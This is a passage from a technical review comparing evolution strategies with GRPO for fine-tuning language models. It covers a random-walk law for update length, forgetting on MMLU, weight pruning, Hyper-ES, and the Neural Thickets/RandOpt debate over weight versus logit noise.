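Moving the parameters a given distance in the GRPO direction lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than moving them the same distance in the ES direction or in random directions. The ES and random directions did similar damage. However, the GRPO model had moved only 1.84 units by the end of training, compared with 173 for the ES model. This experiment separates the effects of distance and direction better than a comparison of finished models does, and it shows that both affect the scores.

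The researchers then mixed the ES and GRPO weights in different proportions. Accuracy changed smoothly between the two models, without the sharp drop that would indicate a loss barrier (a region of high loss between two solutions), even though the two updates were almost perpendicular. Two models can therefore be far apart and still be connected by a path along which the mixed models can perform the trained tasks.

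### The random-walk law

The length of an ES update follows from a short calculation. Consider a weight that doesn't affect the reward, like the second weight in the example. Its noise is unrelated to the scores $Z_i$, so its expected movement is zero. The variance of its movement in one iteration is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i^2 = \frac{\alpha^2}{N},$$

because dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the squares of the $N$ scores add up to $N$. If none of the model's $d$ weights affects the reward, the expected squared length of one update is $\alpha^2 d/N$. Movements in different iterations are independent, so they neither cancel completely nor all point the same way, and their expected squared lengths add up. After $T$ iterations,

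$$\text{expected squared length} = \frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}.$$

This is a random walk, so distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. In Hoy's main experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.00075, $N$ was 30 and $d$ was about 4.02 billion.

| Total iterations | Predicted length | Measured length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 |
| 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 |
| 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 |
| 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 |

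The formula has no free parameters and matches all four measurements to within 1%. In a separate run of 500 iterations, the squared length grew almost exactly linearly, at a rate 3.6% below the prediction for Qwen and 2.4% above it for a Llama model. GRPO's movement levelled off within about 50 steps.

The law failed for the weight vectors that rescale activations in the normalisation layers. Many of these moved quickly at first and then stopped, as they would if the loss curved upward around them. They make up a tiny fraction of the model, so they barely affect its total length.

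Nearly all of an ES update is accumulated random movement. In the simplest version of Hoy's theory, where the reward has a constant slope, at most about 8 billionths of the squared length of one iteration's update lies along that slope. ES can still learn because this small part points in the same direction every iteration and so adds up.

The random part of the update doesn't shrink when the model stops improving. Normalising the rewards gives them the same spread even when they differ only by chance, so every iteration adds about the same squared length. This may explain why HellaSwag scores kept falling in Abdi's experiment after Countdown accuracy had levelled off.

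By the local damage formula, such a walk should on average raise the loss on an old task by

$$\frac{\alpha^2 T}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_{\text{old}},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,H_{\text{old}}$ is again that task's total curvature. The damage should grow in proportion to the number of iterations. Hoy's MMLU losses of 0.5, 1.3, 2.9 and 3.7 points after 100, 200, 300 and 400 iterations roughly fit this pattern, although accuracy isn't the same as loss and the training task changed each time.

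According to the formula, using twice as many copies should halve the damage but double the computation per iteration. Halving $\alpha$ and running twice as many iterations should also halve the damage, while keeping the total movement along a constant slope the same. Smaller steps had the same advantage for Whitelam's mutations.

The law explains the length of the updates better than it explains how ES learns. In Hoy's theory, both methods eventually reach the same optimum in the directions that affect the task, so the ES update should equal the GRPO update plus noise. The cosine between the two updates after Countdown should then be about 0.011, the ratio of their lengths (1.00/87.28), but Hoy and colleagues measured 0.0001. They consider this consistent with their theory if about 100 directions affect the task, but leave a proper estimate of that number to later work. The smaller cosine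 could mean that ES found a different solution, or that most of the GRPO update was also in directions that barely affect the task.

### The reply from larger training sets

Ba, Zheng and colleagues argued in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (August 2026) that large parameter changes need not cause forgetting. They trained three models on school mathematics for two passes through the data, and a reasoning model on a harder mathematics set for one pass. They used 32 noisy copies of each model for ES and eight answers per prompt for GRPO, which made the total computation equal. ES moved the four models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did.

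They tested the models on tasks outside the training, including common-sense questions, Python programming and graduate-level science. They measured how often a single answer was correct and how often at least one of 32 answers was. The table gives changes from the original model in percentage points, averaged over the tasks in each group.

| Model | Method | Trained subject, one answer | Other tasks, one answer | Other tasks, any of 32 |
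|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ES | +2.9 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| | GRPO | +7.8 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ES | +3.9 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| | GRPO | +7.0 | +2.3 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ES | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| | GRPO | +0.5 | +0.9 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | ES | +2.2 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| | GRPO | +5.2 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

None of the ES models shows a large average loss, which is strong evidence that an update can be dozens of times longer than GRPO's without causing broad forgetting. On the other tasks, GRPO gave better single answers in all four models, while ES did better when a task counted as solved if any of 32 answers was correct. ES also improved the models less on the trained subject, so the two methods weren't compared at equal gains.

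The scores for 32 answers show a side effect of GRPO's short updates. A model can come to give a narrower range of answers as training makes high-scoring ones more probable. While the smaller Qwen model trained on school mathematics, its answers to science questions became much less varied with GRPO but stayed fairly stable in variety with ES. The GRPO model might therefore be better for a student who needs one reliable answer, and the ES model for a program that can check many attempts.

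Ba and colleagues attribute Abdi's result to overfitting, because Abdi's group trained on only 200 examples. This is plausible, but Ba's experiments used more data and also differed from Abdi's in training tasks, training length and tests, so they don't isolate overfitting as the cause. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 prompts per task. They saw no overfitting when they tested their ES model on new questions from the same tasks, but the model still lost knowledge measured by MMLU. In both Abdi's and Hoy's studies, GRPO trained on the same small data sets with much less forgetting.

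The random walks may also have been shorter in Ba's experiments. In three of the four models, 92% to 93% of the weights that changed moved by less than 0.0015. If the changes followed a bell curve, the typical movement was about 0.0008. The typical movement in Hoy's Qwen model, estimated from the random-walk law, was 0.0014 after the first task and 0.0027 after the fourth. Its MMLU score had fallen by only half a point after the first task. Ba's results may therefore fit the view that longer random walks do more damage, although different models may tolerate different amounts of movement. Ba and colleagues warn that ES may not preserve abilities consistently through repeated training on new tasks.

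### Removing the small changes

Ba and colleagues also reset the smallest weight changes to zero after training. Performance on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they removed a very large share of the changes. They concluded that ES improves a model mainly through a small group of weights that change the most, many of them in the normalisation and attention layers.

In the smaller Qwen model, resetting 92% of the changes left an update 64% as long as the original. In a random walk whose changes follow a bell curve, the largest 8% of changes would account for a similar share of the length. These large changes would also contain a disproportionate share of any small useful shift that ES had added to all the weights. The result could therefore occur with or without a special group of useful weights.

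Rounding may have affected which weights changed most. In the DeepSeek model, the largest change was exactly 0.015625, and it occurred in 144 weights, mostly in normalisation layers. This equals the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 2 to 4, so a smaller intended change to a weight in that range could have been rounded up to 0.015625 when the program stored the weight.

### Searching along useful directions

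ES can also avoid most of the random walk by adding noise to far fewer numbers. *HYPER-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem that Hoy's theory describes. With 4 billion weights, a random direction is typically about 89.999 degrees from the one that lowers the loss most, and the best of 30 random directions is hardly closer. Gu and colleagues also prove that the irrelevant parts of the updates accumulate as a random walk, even if the model makes little progress.

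Hyper-ES uses gradients to find a few useful directions and ES to combine them. It divides the training data into up to ten subsets and runs seven steps of GRPO on each, using LoRA. Each short run produces a weight change that improves the model slightly. ES then searches for the best mix of these changes in each layer. For a model with about half a billion weights, it adjusts only 960 numbers, which control how much of each change to use and how many of its entries to drop.

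Gu and colleagues report about 1% better performance than GRPO with LoRA, with 10% fewer gradient updates. Noise in the 960 numbers moves the model only through combinations of changes that came from training on the task. This should limit the directions in which ES can drift, but it doesn't guarantee better retention, because a direction that helps mathematics may still harm other abilities. All six test sets in the comparison were mathematics.

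### Random changes that improve a model

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (March 2026) found that random changes to a large model's weights often improve it on a particular task. They propose that large pretrained models lie in a "thicket" of nearby models, each good at different tasks.

Gan and Isola measured how common these improvements are with solution density, defined as

$$\delta(m) = P\big[s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m\big],$$

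where $s$ is the score on a task, $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each weight, and $m$ is the required improvement. If 50 of 1,000 random changes raise accuracy by at least 5 percentage points, the density at that margin is 5%. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, density rose steadily with size.

Fisher's model would suggest the opposite if every weight counted as a separate trait, because a random mutation should then be less likely to help a larger model. The changes were also very long. Noise of this size changes a model with 7 billion weights by about 420 units, compared with 1 to 2 units for GRPO in Hoy's experiments. Larger models may have many more weights but not many more directions that matter for a given task. Ba and colleagues found a related pattern, in which ES needed fewer noisy copies to train larger models well.

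To see whether the same changes help on every task, Gan and Isola tested 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. They ranked the copies on each task and calculated the correlation $C_{jk}$ between the rankings for every pair of tasks. Spectral discordance is 1 minus the average correlation:

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j\ne k} C_{jk},$$

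where $M$ is the number of tasks. If every task ranks the copies in the same order, $D$ is 0. If the rankings are unrelated, it is 1. With three tasks and correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it is 0.8.

Discordance also rose with model size. Gan and Isola concluded that the copies are specialists, because those that improved most on one task tended to do worse on others. This resembles pleiotropy in organisms, but a discordance near 1 shows only that success on one task is a poor predictor of success on another. Systematic trade-offs between all the tasks would push it above 1. Chance variation in the test scores would also make the rankings look less related.

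A simpler experiment suggested that varied pretraining creates the thicket. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves such as straight lines and waves. When a network had been pretrained on many types of curve, small random changes to its parameters made it continue a test line in many different ways, some of them accurate. Without pretraining, such changes had almost no effect. A network pretrained only on straight lines was already too accurate for them to improve.

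Gan and Isola turned the finding into a training method called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, keeps the 50 that score best on a small set of examples, and combines their answers to each new question by voting. Its accuracy was competitive with GRPO and ES for the same amount of training computation, but every answer requires running 50 models. Gan and Isola acknowledge that some of the improvement comes from better answer formatting.

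### Noise on the outputs instead

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced RandOpt's gains but questioned the explanation. They left the weights unchanged and added random numbers to the logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Each version of the model had its own fixed random number for every token, so it always favoured some tokens and avoided others. As in RandOpt, they kept the 50 best versions and took a vote.

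The table gives the accuracy of OLMo 3 7B in per cent. The last row uses ordinary random sampling from the original model followed by a vote, without selecting better versions.

| Method | Countdown | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 66.6 | 87.5 | 63.3 | 64.3 |
| Noise in weights, 5,000 tries | 91.7 | 89.8 | 80.7 | 76.1 |
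| Noise in logits, 1,000 tries | 90.7 | 91.9 | 81.3 | 73.2 |
| Ordinary sampling and voting | 92.1 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 74.4 |

When weight noise and logit noise each had 5,000 tries, their results were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit noise was better in three and worse in three. The improvements therefore don't require specialised models nearby in weight space. Varied answers and voting explain most of the improvement in strong models, while selecting good versions matters more in weak ones.

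Some apparent specialists had learned very little about their task. After RandOpt, a small Qwen model classified chemical reactions with 24.9% accuracy, compared with at most 6.9% for ordinary sampling and voting. But it answered with the most common class 76% of the time, and always giving that answer would have achieved 31.9% accuracy.

A bias toward certain tokens can also create side effects without removing any knowledge. If one version of a model is more likely to put its answers in the required format, it may score better on mathematics and worse on stories. Palit and colleagues likewise found that a shift shared by many answers could hide facts that a model still stored.

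Dufour and colleagues approximated weight noise as a simple shift in the logits to explain why the two kinds of noise had similar effects. At a noise level of 0.001, the approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in which token the model ranked first. This fell to 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005, where the approximation misses more than half of the changes. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that useful specialists may still exist near a model's weights, and that models with more than 7 billion parameters, the largest size they tested on language, may behave differently.
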